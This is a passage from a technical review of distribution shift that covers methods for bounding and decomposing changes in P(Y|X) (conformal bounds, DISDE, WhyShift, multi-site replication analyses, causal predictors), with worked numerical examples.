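Ai and Ren tried this on census data, using data from New Yorkers to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. Each prediction was a set of one or both answers, meant to include the right one 80% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of that, and so did weighting for the covariate shift, though by less. Their method came close to 80% or exceeded it for a wide range of ρ between 0.005 and 0.04. A method that allowed for any change of the same total size in the joint distribution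 was far too conservative. Its sets were larger than necessary, and in simulations its intervals were often infinitely long.

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, use a different limit to apply the results of randomised trials to new populations. Among people with the same treatment and recorded characteristics, each outcome must be between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely in the target as in the trial. Setting Λ = 1 gives the fixed-conditional assumption. To find the highest possible average outcome, they multiply the probabilities of the highest outcomes by Λ and those of the lowest by 1/Λ, choosing the cutoff so that the probabilities still sum to 1. They find the lowest possible average the same way, but multiply the probabilities of the lowest outcomes by Λ and those of the highest by 1/Λ.

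For the diagnostic test, Λ = 2 puts the chance of illness after a positive result between 7.7% and 30.8%, and the target prevalence between 1.7% and 6.9%. If the change was a label shift, the true prevalence is 20%, far outside the prevalence range. That range would reach 20% only if Λ were about 7.

Choosing the limit is the weak point of both methods, because the target inputs contain no information about it. Ai and Ren suggest using knowledge of the application, estimating an upper bound for ρ from a small labelled target sample, or reporting results for several values. They leave the best way to estimate ρ from few labels to future work. Another approach uses the size of the covariate shift as a guide to the size of the Y|X shift. Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing groups within the trial, such as younger and older participants, to see how much a recorded characteristic changes the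 outcomes. They describe this only as a rough guide, and an unrecorded characteristic could matter more.

The guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low. If someone chooses ρ = 0.01 and the true value is 0.04, a nominal 90% interval may contain the true label only 86% of the time. In one of Asiaee and colleagues' simulations, the bounds almost never contained the true effect at Λ = 1, but did so 98% of the time at Λ = 1.4. An ordinary confidence interval that assumed a fixed conditional became narrower as the trial grew, and contained the true effect less often. A limit based on experience with small shifts can also be too low. In the diagnostic test, the label shift produces a divergence of about 1.09 among people who test positive, 27 times the largest ρ in the census experiment.

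Asiaee and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest Λ that would overturn the conclusion, rather than choosing a limit. For a treatment effect, this is the value at which the range first includes zero. A doctor who treats anyone more likely than not to be ill would not treat a patient who tests positive in the source, and that conclusion holds until Λ reaches 3.25. The doctor must judge whether illness among people who test positive could be 3.25 times as common in the target as in the source. This is possible if the disease itself has become much more common.

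## How much of a failure comes from a changed conditional

Tests with labels from both populations can show that P(Y|X) has changed, but not how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from that change. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a method called DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition") that divides the lost accuracy between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X).

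### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Let Rₛ(x) be a model's average loss on source cases with input x, and Rₜ(x) its average loss on target cases with the same input. The model makes the same prediction at x in both populations, so Rₛ(x) and Rₜ(x) can differ only if P(Y|x) differs. But the comparison needs cases with input x from both populations. If the source contains nobody over 80, Rₛ(x) is undefined for an 85-year-old, and no one can tell whether the model's errors at that age come from a changed conditional.

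Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two populations at inputs that are common in both. Writing p(x) for the density of inputs in the source and q(x) for their density in the target, they define a shared distribution with density

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This density is high where p and q are both high, and close to zero where either is close to zero. If the inputs have not shifted, it equals both p and q.

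Weighting the source and target cases can approximate the shared distribution, which no real population has. Each source case gets the weight q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]. In an equal mixture of the two populations, this is the probability that a case with input x came from the target, and a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs estimates it. Each target case gets the weight p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], the probability that it came from the source. These weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas importance weights can be very large.

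The change in average loss from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

1. **Input shift, source to shared.** This is the change in loss when the inputs go from the source distribution to the shared one and the labels still follow the source's conditional. It is large if the target has more of the hard cases that the source also contains.
2. **Y|X shift.** The inputs keep the shared distribution while the conditional changes from the source's to the target's.
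3. **Input shift, shared to target.** The inputs go from the shared distribution to the target's, with labels that follow the target's conditional. This term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

In the earlier example of two age groups, the model errs on 5% of younger patients in both populations. Older patients make up a fifth of the source and half of the target, and a new form of the illness raises the model's error rate on them from 20% to 35%. The overall error therefore rises from 8% to 20%. The shared distribution is 68% younger and 32% older, and the model's error on it is 9.8% with the source's conditional and 14.5% with the target's. The three terms are 1.8, 4.8 and 5.5 points, which add up to 12 before rounding. The second term is the Y|X shift, which accounts for 40% of the rise.

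Each term suggests a different remedy. If the first term is large, reweighting the source data may be enough. If the Y|X term is large, developers may need many new target labels or additional inputs. If the last term is large, they can collect labels for the kinds of people missing from the source data.

### Employment in West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. The Y|X shift accounted for 6.29 points of the drop, or about three quarters, and the two input terms accounted for 0.78 and 1.35 points. The standard errors were between 0.66 and 0.97 points, so the Y|X term is clearly above zero, but the two input terms might be due to chance.

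The researchers had created this shift by withholding education from the model. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so it acted as an unrecorded cause with a different distribution in each state. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Part of that gain may be unrelated to the shift, since education would help predict employment even if its distribution were the same in both states.

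They also created two shifts by selecting people by age, a recorded input, which kept the conditional fixed. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17.4 points on the general population. DISDE attributed 17.2 of those points to inputs that were rare or absent in the source, and almost none to a Y|X shift. When young people were merely overrepresented, the three terms were 2.03, 0.27 and 5.15. In the first case, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the second, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80% without new labels.

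### Drops between states, cities and years

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to naturally occurring shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with labels for whether someone earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two have labels for the severity of traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes.

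Liu and colleagues trained 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, for the decomposition. The table shows the seven cases they chose to represent the range of shifts. R² measures how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from Y\|X shift | R² |
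|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

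The last case is artificial because Liu and colleagues sampled Californians by age, so the 0% is only a check on the method. Among the natural cases, the Y|X shift accounts for most of the drop in all five that cross a state or national border, but for little of it in the one that compares two years in the same state.

Choosing a model by its source accuracy worked well only in the two cases at the bottom of the table, where input shift dominated. There, models that did better in the source usually also did better in the target. In the other cases, the relation was much looser. It was loosest for accidents, although the Y|X share there was only 60%, so the share alone does not determine how misleading source accuracy will be.

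Liu and colleagues give two figures for how often a Y|X shift is the main cause of a drop in accuracy, both for 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The figure is 80% in their introduction and 87.2% in their results. In the results, they also report that a Y|X shift accounts for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of pairs.

That description can't be right. The six natural settings have 169 possible targets (50 + 50 + 3 + 50 + 13 + 3), including New York in 2017, where accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. No whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2% either, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 comes to 70.2%. Most likely, 80% refers to all 169 pairs and 87.2% to a smaller group of perhaps 47 pairs with large drops.

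The study's August 2025 revision, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, is larger and has a new title, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. It covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The abstract describes Y|X shifts as the "most prevalent" kind but gives neither percentage.

### Missing variables

Like Zeng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues conjecture that Y|X shifts are common in tabular data because of missing variables, such as local economic and political conditions that affect people's incomes. They expect fewer such shifts in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to predict the label.

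Text may be less self-contained than this suggests. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide shifts in language data into observable and unobservable parts. They argue that established methods address only the observable part, and that unobserved variables can bias both the training and evaluation of language models.

A comparison with race and sex gives the conjecture some support. Researchers often study distribution shift by treating demographic groups as separate domains. Liu and colleagues took five datasets that are popular for this purpose, trained a model on the largest group in each, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They measured its

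relative regret = (target error of the source model / lowest target error of any model of the same type) − 1

If the source model gets 22% of target cases wrong and the best possible model gets 20% wrong, the relative regret is 10%. Relative regret was small between men and women in all five datasets, and usually much larger between places. This is consistent with the missing variables being mostly local, since men and women in the same state share a labour market and prices, while Californians and Puerto Ricans do not.

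However, a small relative regret doesn't prove that P(Y|X) is the same in both groups. Suppose that at some input the label is "yes" for 20% of source cases and 40% of target cases. The best guess is "no" in both, so the relative regret is zero although the probability has doubled. DISDE would count this change as a 20-point rise in error at that input. A large Y|X term therefore doesn't guarantee that a better model exists, because the target's labels may be harder to predict.

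### Finding where the conditional changed

An average over all shared inputs doesn't show which people the model now gets wrong. Liu and colleagues propose a way to find them when some target labels are available:

1. Weight the source and target cases so that both have the shared distribution of inputs.
2. Train one predictor on the weighted source cases and another on the weighted target cases.
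3. Calculate the absolute difference between the two predictions for every case.
4. Train a small decision tree to predict this difference from the inputs. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar cases, and the groups with the largest differences are those where the conditional seems to have changed most.

For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree based on XGBoost selected college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked 34.5 to 49.5 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. A tree based on neural networks selected college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35.5 hours, in any occupation. Adding 250 labelled examples of Puerto Ricans from the identified group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

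The two groups overlap but are not the same, so the result depends partly on the kind of model. The tree also searches for the largest differences between two fitted predictors, and some of those differences will be estimation errors. A group found this way is a hypothesis that needs testing on fresh labels. Liu and colleagues present the case study as a heuristic illustration.

Professional jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Liu and colleagues therefore added English proficiency, which the survey records but their dataset had left out. This reduced the drop for a model moved from California to Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

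Adding English proficiency may have raised the California model's accuracy in Puerto Rico even if language was not the missing cause. In these data, 41.1% of Californians and only 10.6% of Puerto Ricans earned more than $50,000, so anything that makes the model predict low incomes more often will tend to raise its accuracy in Puerto Rico. If people with poor English earn less in California, a model that has learned this will predict low incomes for many Puerto Ricans. It will usually be right, even if the real reason is that wages are lower across the island. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would be right for 89.4% of Puerto Ricans, while the California model reached only about 80% with English proficiency included.

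### How much the split depends on the analyst's choices

DISDE's shared distribution is one of many input distributions that the comparison could use. In the example with two age groups, the new illness raises the error among older patients by 15 points. A fifth of the source's patients are older, so with the source's inputs the Y|X shift would account for 3 of the 12 points, or 25%. Half of the target's patients are older, so with the target's inputs it would account for 7.5 points, or 63%. The shared distribution gives 40%, and all three answers are valid.

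Cai and colleagues tried several shared distributions, including one proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little. In the example, that distribution gives 36% instead of 40%. But all the distributions they tried concentrate on inputs that are common in both populations, so they are bound to be fairly similar.

Another solution is to average over the two orders in which the inputs and the conditional could change, which gives (3 + 7.5)/2 = 5.25 points. Such averages are called Shapley values. Haoran Zhang and others proposed a method based on them at about the same time, but Cai and colleagues object that it does not deal with differences in overlap.

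DISDE's last term, which counts as input shift, can also include much of the performance loss caused by a changed conditional. In the earlier diagnostic test example, prevalence rises from 1% to 20%. In the source, even a positive result means only a 15.4% chance of illness, so a model that always predicts the more likely outcome classifies everyone as healthy. It is wrong about 1% of people in the source and 20% in the target.

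DISDE attributes 8.7 of these 19 points to the Y|X shift and 10.3 to input shift, but if only the inputs had shifted, the error would have risen by just 2.5 points. DISDE's last term, which measures the input shift from the shared distribution to the target, is large because it uses the target's conditional, under which most people who test positive are ill, and positive results are more common in the target than in the shared distribution.

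Cai and colleagues also allow the decomposition to use other variables in place of X, including Y itself. The model misclassifies every ill person and no healthy people in both populations, so a decomposition based on Y would attribute all 19 points to the change in prevalence and none to a change in the model's performance given the label. This attribution is more useful for a diagnostic test, because the disease causes the result and the test works as it did before. A large Y|X term can therefore come from an ordinary label shift.

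The choice of features also matters. Cai and colleagues studied models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on those from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with DANN, which learns features whose distribution looks the same in the source and the target. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, with the model's learned features in place of X.

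| Term | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift, source to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Change in the label given the features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Feature shift, shared to target | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN removed most of the loss from feature shift, as it was designed to. But the relation between its features and the labels was less stable, so it lost about as much accuracy overall. The images were the same in both columns, so "Y|X shift" describes a population change together with a particular representation of the inputs.

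The choice of populations limits how far the WhyShift percentages generalise. Of the 169 pairs, 153 come from one American survey. In 150 of those, the target is another state or Puerto Rico, and each of the three tasks uses a single source state. If California's incomes are unusual, all 50 income pairs will be affected. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using all 51 places in the survey as both sources and targets, which gives 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 pairs. They too found Y|X shifts to be more prevalent than input shifts. But they used the same tasks and survey, so their result is little evidence about hospital records or bank data.

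A large Y|X term doesn't show why the conditional changed. DISDE would give the same 100% for taxi rides in Bogotá whether the city had different unrecorded traffic conditions or its taxis recorded ride length differently. The first would require new inputs, and the second would require correcting the labels.

### Adapting to a changed conditional

Distributionally robust optimisation addresses uncertain shifts by training a model to do as well as possible under the worst distribution in some set around the source. Wang and colleagues found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of underlying model and the tuning of its settings mattered more than the shape or size of the set. In the original study, ensembles of decision trees had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven cases, but they lost as much accuracy between source and target as other methods.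 Liu and colleagues suggest that the ensembles fit the source better.

Stress tests may give some warning before a model is used elsewhere. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* (2025) splits data by summary statistics, such as how much information the inputs contain about the label. These splits made training and test data differ much more than random splits did, and were often more realistic tests. Sometimes they did not predict performance on the real target, and synthetic data designed to resemble that target then helped.

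A few target labels provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues found that choosing a model's settings by its accuracy on target data substantially improved both robust methods and tree ensembles, while three ways of choosing them on source data gave similar results to one another. Zeng and colleagues used target labels for training, along with a language model that might supply some of the knowledge missing from the table.

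They turned each row of a census table into text, using phrases of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model, which they left unchanged, converted each text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network on source embeddings to predict the label, and adjusted it with 32 labelled cases from the target.

The comparison counts only the source–target pairs in which the best method beat the second best by more than one percentage point. The table shows how often the network trained on embeddings came first, compared with methods that used the original tabular data.

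| Task | No adjustment to the target | Adjusted with 32 target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Zeng and colleagues used 32 labelled target cases to choose settings even for the unadjusted networks. They therefore also compared two ways of using 64 labels. For predicting moving house or public insurance, splitting the labels evenly between adjustment and choosing settings worked better than using all 64 to choose settings.

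The adjustment helped most where the conditional had changed most. For public insurance, it improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs, but by 5.4 points over the 500 worst. This is consistent with the 32 cases correcting a Y|X shift and not merely adding to the training data.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the network an embedding of background information about each state, such as Wikipedia's description of its economy. For public insurance, this added 1.4 points on average after adjustment. But everyone in a state gets the same description, so a network trained on a single source state cannot learn from that state's data how a different economy would change the relation between someone's characteristics and their insurance. Learning that would require labels from several states.

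## Experiments repeated at many sites

Two states or cities differ in so many ways that a Y|X shift between them is unsurprising. Psychologists who repeat an experiment in several laboratories try to keep such differences small by using the same materials, procedure and measurements at every site. Each site also records its own outcomes, so researchers can check the fixed-conditional assumption under conditions that favour it.

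In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) did this with 680 studies, each testing one of 25 hypotheses at one of 65 sites. (Ying Jin is a different researcher from the Jin of the language experiments.) The data come from two projects. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated 13 psychology findings, such as that people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested ten hypotheses about moral judgement in 29 populations. (There are 25 hypotheses rather than 23, presumably because some findings involve more than one test.) The Many Labs sites volunteered, while the leader of the Pipeline project invited laboratories where theory predicted that the original results would hold.

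### Carrying an effect from one site to another

Most of the studies are randomised experiments, so the quantity to transfer is an average treatment effect, the mean outcome of treated participants minus that of controls. The inputs are characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The fixed-conditional assumption implies that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average response to the treatment at both sites.

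For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. Using all the source data but only the participants' characteristics from the target, they calculated a 95% prediction interval for the target's result and checked whether the result fell inside it. Nobody knows the true effect at any site, so the intervals predict the estimate from the target's own data and allow for sampling error at both sites. If the assumptions behind them are right, about 95% of the intervals should contain the target's estimate.

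One set of intervals was calculated on the assumption that the two populations were identical. Two others were calculated on the assumption that only the inputs differed, with the source's effect adjusted for that difference. One of these used entropy balancing, which weights the source participants so that their average characteristics match the target's. The other used doubly robust estimation, which combines weighting with a model of the outcome.

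All three sets of intervals fell short of 95% coverage in both projects. The adjusted intervals sometimes had lower coverage than the unadjusted ones, because they understated the uncertainty that remained after the adjustment. Adjusting also did not reliably bring the source's estimate closer to the target's.

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) reanalyzed the Pipeline data in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* and pointed out that unstable weights may explain part of this failure. But the unadjusted intervals use no weights and also failed, so the sites must have differed in some way. A single unusual site could push coverage below 95% by itself, because a hypothesis tested at 36 sites gives 1,260 ordered pairs and each site appears in 70 of them. However, one unusual site is unlikely to explain a shortfall in two separate projects. Most plausibly, the fixed-conditional assumption failed even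 here, at least for this short list of characteristics.

Jin and colleagues mention an evaluation of another multi-site dataset in which adjusted estimates were unbiased on average across sites. This is compatible with their result, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If adjusted estimates are 0.2 too high for half of the targets and 0.2 too low for the rest, their average bias is zero, but every interval narrower than ±0.2 misses the true value.

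### Jobs programmes and failed replications

Large trials of social programmes support the same conclusion. In *Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021), Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed three American experiments on welfare-to-work programmes from 1988 to 1994, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. Each site randomly assigned people to a job training programme or to a group barred from it. The outcome was whether they had a job two years later.

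Lu and colleagues weighted the participants at each site to resemble the whole population on 23 characteristics, including past earnings, number of children and whether they had finished high school. If these characteristics explained why the programmes worked better in some places than in others, the weighting should have made the effects more similar. After allowing for sampling error, the standard deviation of the true effects across sites fell only from 6.0 to 5.7 percentage points. By this measure, the characteristics explained just under 10% of the variance (1 − (5.7/6.0)²).

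That figure is imprecise. Weighting reduced the median effective sample size per site from 729 to 181, and the 95% confidence interval for the second standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. At the lower end, the characteristics would explain 64% of the variance, and at the upper end, adjustment would have made the sites less alike. Weighting also changed which experiment looked least effective, so the mix of participants mattered for some comparisons even though the overall spread stayed about the same.

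The same question arises when a replication contradicts an original study. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) divided the gap between the results of original and repeated behavioural experiments into sampling variability (including publication bias), differences in recorded characteristics, and a remainder. They found little evidence that recorded characteristics contributed much. In some cases the data were too noisy to tell, but in others they found strong evidence that a reliable replication would have to account for further characteristics.

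### Measuring both shifts in standard deviations

These results suggest that Y|X shifts are larger than input shifts, but the comparison depends on the units. To put the two on a common scale, Jin and colleagues first split the difference between two sites' effects. Suppose that half of the participants receive the treatment. Let R be twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for a control, so that the average of R is the treatment effect. Let m(x) be the average of R among source participants with characteristics x. Then

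target effect − source effect = [Eₜ m(X) − Eₛ m(X)] + Eₜ[R − m(X)]

where Eₛ and Eₜ are averages over the source and target populations. The part in the first brackets comes from the shift in inputs. The last term comes from the Y|X shift, and is zero if the conditional is fixed.

They then define two measures:

- **Y|X shift** = Eₜ[R − m(X)] / SDₛ[R − m(X)], ignoring the sign
- **Input shift** = √(average of [(Eₜ Xₗ − Eₛ Xₗ) / SDₛ(Xₗ)]²), where the average runs over the recorded characteristics Xₗ

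SDₛ is the standard deviation in the source. The second formula assumes that the characteristics are uncorrelated and gives the typical difference between the two populations in standard deviations. If three characteristics differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, the measure is 0.22. Jin and colleagues did not simply standardise the first part of the split, because m(X) often hardly varies in social science data, and dividing by a standard deviation close to zero gives erratic results.

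On these measures, the Y|X shift was smaller than the input shift for most pairs of sites in both projects. Pairs with a larger input shift also tended to have a larger Y|X shift. Both shifts were usually larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites.

A Y|X shift can change the effect more than an input shift does, even when it is smaller in standard deviations. Suppose the outcome has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so R − m(X) has a standard deviation of about 2. A Y|X shift of 0.1 then changes the treatment effect by 0.2. The input shift of 0.22 is more than twice as large, but it changes the effect by less than 0.04 if m(X) depends linearly on the three characteristics and has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Recorded characteristics that barely predict how people respond to a treatment can't explain much of the difference between sites,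 even if they shift a lot.

The pattern depends on how one measures the shifts. When Jin and colleagues tried measures without the standardisation or the stable formula for input shift, either the input shift no longer bounded the Y|X shift or the resulting intervals were much wider.

### A model of many small accidents

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model. In every population, the outcome is the same function of the treatment, the recorded characteristics X and some unrecorded characteristics U. The model creates the target population by dividing the source population into M groups of equal size according to X and U, multiplying the size of each group by an independent random weight that averages 1, and rescaling the total. The weights represent the many small accidents that affect who takes part in a study and how it runs, without favouring any particular direction.

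When M is large, the difference between the source and target sample averages of any quantity ψ is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

(1/nₛ + 1/nₜ) Var(ψ) + δ² Var(E[ψ | X, U])

where nₛ and nₜ are the sample sizes and δ² is the variance of the weights divided by M. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the difference between the populations, and larger samples don't reduce it. If δ² is 0.01, two sites with 200 participants each have a standardised difference of about 0.14 on a typical characteristic. With 20,000 participants each, the difference is still about 0.10, although sampling error alone would produce only 0.01.

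The recorded characteristics thus show the strength of the random changes, δ², which is the same for unrecorded characteristics. For a recorded characteristic, the two variances in the formula are equal. For R − m(X), the second is smaller, because much of the variation in R comes from randomly assigning people to treatment or control, which works the same way at every site. In the example where R − m(X) has a standard deviation of 2, suppose that the treatment's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 among people with the same recorded characteristics. Then δ² contributes only (0.5/2)² = 1/16 as much to the Y|X measure as to the input measure. The Y|X shift is therefore smaller partly because of the scale on which Jin and colleagues measure it.

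Sampling error may also explain some of the correlation between the two measured shifts, because it inflates both, and more so at sites with fewer participants. Even if all the populations were identical, both measures would typically be around 0.14 for sites with 100 participants each and 0.07 for sites with 400.

### Narrower intervals than the worst case

If the Y|X shift is no larger than the input shift, the target's result should lie within

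adjusted effect ± input shift × SDₛ[R − m(X)]

With an adjusted effect of 0.5, an input shift of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 2, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. Such intervals use no outcomes from the target, and they reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses in both projects.

The random-shift model does not guarantee this success. It implies that the Y|X shift tends to be smaller than the input shift, but not that it is smaller 95% of the time. If the two shifts were equally strong and there were many recorded characteristics, the interval would contain the result only about 68% of the time, the chance that a normal variable is within one standard deviation of its mean. For the interval to contain the result 95% of the time, the Y|X shift must typically be about half as strong as the input shift. It was weak enough in these projects, but this is known from the data and does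 not follow from the model.

Jin and colleagues also calculated worst-case bounds for a Y|X shift of limited size. They set the limit from the real differences between sites, which nobody would know in practice. These bounds also covered the results, but were much wider. The random-shift model suggests they were wider because the effects of a worst-case change on the average add up across groups, while random changes mostly cancel. For small changes of the same overall size spread over M groups, the worst case moves the average about √M times as far as a typical random change, or ten times as far with 100 groups.

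When the same sites have results for other hypotheses, researchers can use those results to estimate the usual ratio of Y|X shift to input shift, instead of assuming it is at most 1. With this adjustment, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as narrow as those based on the true ratios for the hypothesis in question.

### Missing causes and independent mechanisms

In these experiments, the size of the input shift apparently helped predict the size of the Y|X shift, which it should not do if mechanisms and inputs change independently. The finding is compatible with independence because the recorded characteristics, X, leave out some of the causes, U. In the random-shift model, the mechanism stays fixed, but the same chance differences in recruitment, E, alter both X and U, which gives the graph X ← E → U → Y. For example, a laboratory in another country may recruit people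 who are younger and better educated, and who also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a change in P(X) could be a reason to think P(Y|X) has stayed the same. But if important causes of Y were not recorded, a large change in P(X) means they have probably changed too.

### When the visible shift is a poor guide

Jin and colleagues limit their claims to settings like these projects, where researchers try to keep everything the same but small, unintended differences remain. The model does not cover studies in which researchers deliberately recruit students at one site and middle-aged people at another, or change the experimental materials. In an extreme case, researchers could recruit participants so that the recorded characteristics match exactly. The input shift would then be zero and the interval above would have no width, even though unrecorded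 characteristics might still differ.

A test of a milder departure from the model used data on four hypotheses from 13 groups of participants. The researchers who collected the data had deliberately chosen diverse online and offline populations. Adjusting for recorded characteristics again failed to restore coverage. The input shift still bounded the Y|X shift for most pairs, but by a much larger margin, so the intervals covered the results and were wider than necessary. One likely reason is that the researchers had diversified mainly what they could observe, which enlarges the input shift without necessarily enlarging the Y|X shift.

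The error can also go the other way. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) describes random changes in P(Y|X) that leave the inputs untouched. For example, an airline's schedule may stay the same from day to day while the weather changes every flight's chance of delay. The model in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, by Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, allows arbitrary changes in the inputs alongside many small random shocks to the relation between inputs and outcomes. Random changes therefore make the visible shift informative only if they affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics with similar strength, and the evidence that they do comes mostly from replication projects. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), which applies a similar model to changes over time, calls its assumption strong and cites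 the replication evidence in support.

Jin and Rothenhäusler extended the model to populations that differ both systematically and at random. A systematic difference arises, for example, when a hospital specialises in older patients. They first reweight the data to correct for systematic changes in a few characteristics, which they identify by looking for differences too large to come from the random changes. They treat the remaining differences as extra uncertainty instead of reweighting for them. If there are no systematic changes, their method fits a model of the outcome to the source data and averages its predictions over a mix of source and target participants.

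On one Pipeline hypothesis, this reduced the typical error by up to 40% compared with a standard doubly robust estimate. On the deliberately diverse populations, the new intervals reached at least 95% coverage for every target group. A balancing method that assumes a fixed conditional also came close to 95% coverage there, but its errors were usually larger.

They then returned to the census data on income, using one state's data to estimate the share of people in another who earn more than $50,000. Their estimates were more accurate than reweighted ones, but their intervals still missed the true share too often for several target states, including California, New York and Tennessee. State samples are so large that sampling error is tiny, so nearly all of the interval's width must come from the estimated random shift. Wages and prices differ between states for lasting reasons, and a model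 that treats the shift as the sum of many small random changes probably understates how much such differences can change P(Y|X).

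## Whether predictors built on causes transfer better

If P(Y | causes) stays fixed when a population changes, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new domain than a model that uses every available input.

### A guarantee about the worst case

The rule has a mathematical basis. Suppose Y = f(causes) + N, where the noise N has variance σ² and is independent of the causes. If outside changes to the inputs don't alter the process that produces Y, then predicting with f gives a mean squared error of σ² in every resulting population, however large the changes are.

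In some of these populations, the inputs that are not causes have become unrelated to Y, as if someone had set them at random. No predictor can have an error below σ² there, so no predictor can have a worst-case error below σ². The causal predictor is thus "minimax optimal": its maximum error is as small as possible. Zuo and Wang attribute this result to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. It requires three conditions:

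- The inputs include every direct cause of Y and share no hidden common cause with it.
- Y's own mechanism, including its noise, is the same in every domain.
- The other inputs can change by any amount.

Suppose an exposure C causes an illness of severity Y = C + N, which causes a symptom S = Y + M, where N and M are independent noise terms with variance 1. Predicting Y from C alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both inputs is (C + S)/2, with an error of 0.5. If something unrelated to the illness raises the symptom by δ in the target, this error becomes 0.5 + δ²/4, while the error from C alone stays at 1. The causal predictor is better only if δ is more than about 1.4. It has the smaller worst-case error if δ can be arbitrarily large, but a shift big enough to make it better may never happen.

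The guarantee concerns the largest possible error and does not promise a smaller drop in classification accuracy.

### Sixteen tasks and several sets of features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the rule on 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the inputs using published research and, for intensive care data, a doctor's advice. The table shows how they sorted the inputs for the diabetes task, where they trained models on white Americans and tested them on people of other races.

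| Group | Criterion | Inputs in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or plausibly affects the label, perhaps with an effect in the other direction too | The four above and 13 others, including body mass index, income, diet and exercise |
| Anticausal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since a cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
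| Other | No clear causal link | State, survey year |

For their main comparison, Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models of up to 23 types, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. Models that used all the inputs had the best accuracy in both the source and target domains in all 16 tasks, up to sampling error. Models that used the arguably causal inputs came next, and those that used only the causal inputs came last.

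The size of the advantage varied widely. In the diabetes task, target accuracy was between about 82.5% and 83.5% whichever inputs the models used. This task is a weak test because most people don't have diabetes, and none of the models did much better than guessing that nobody has it.

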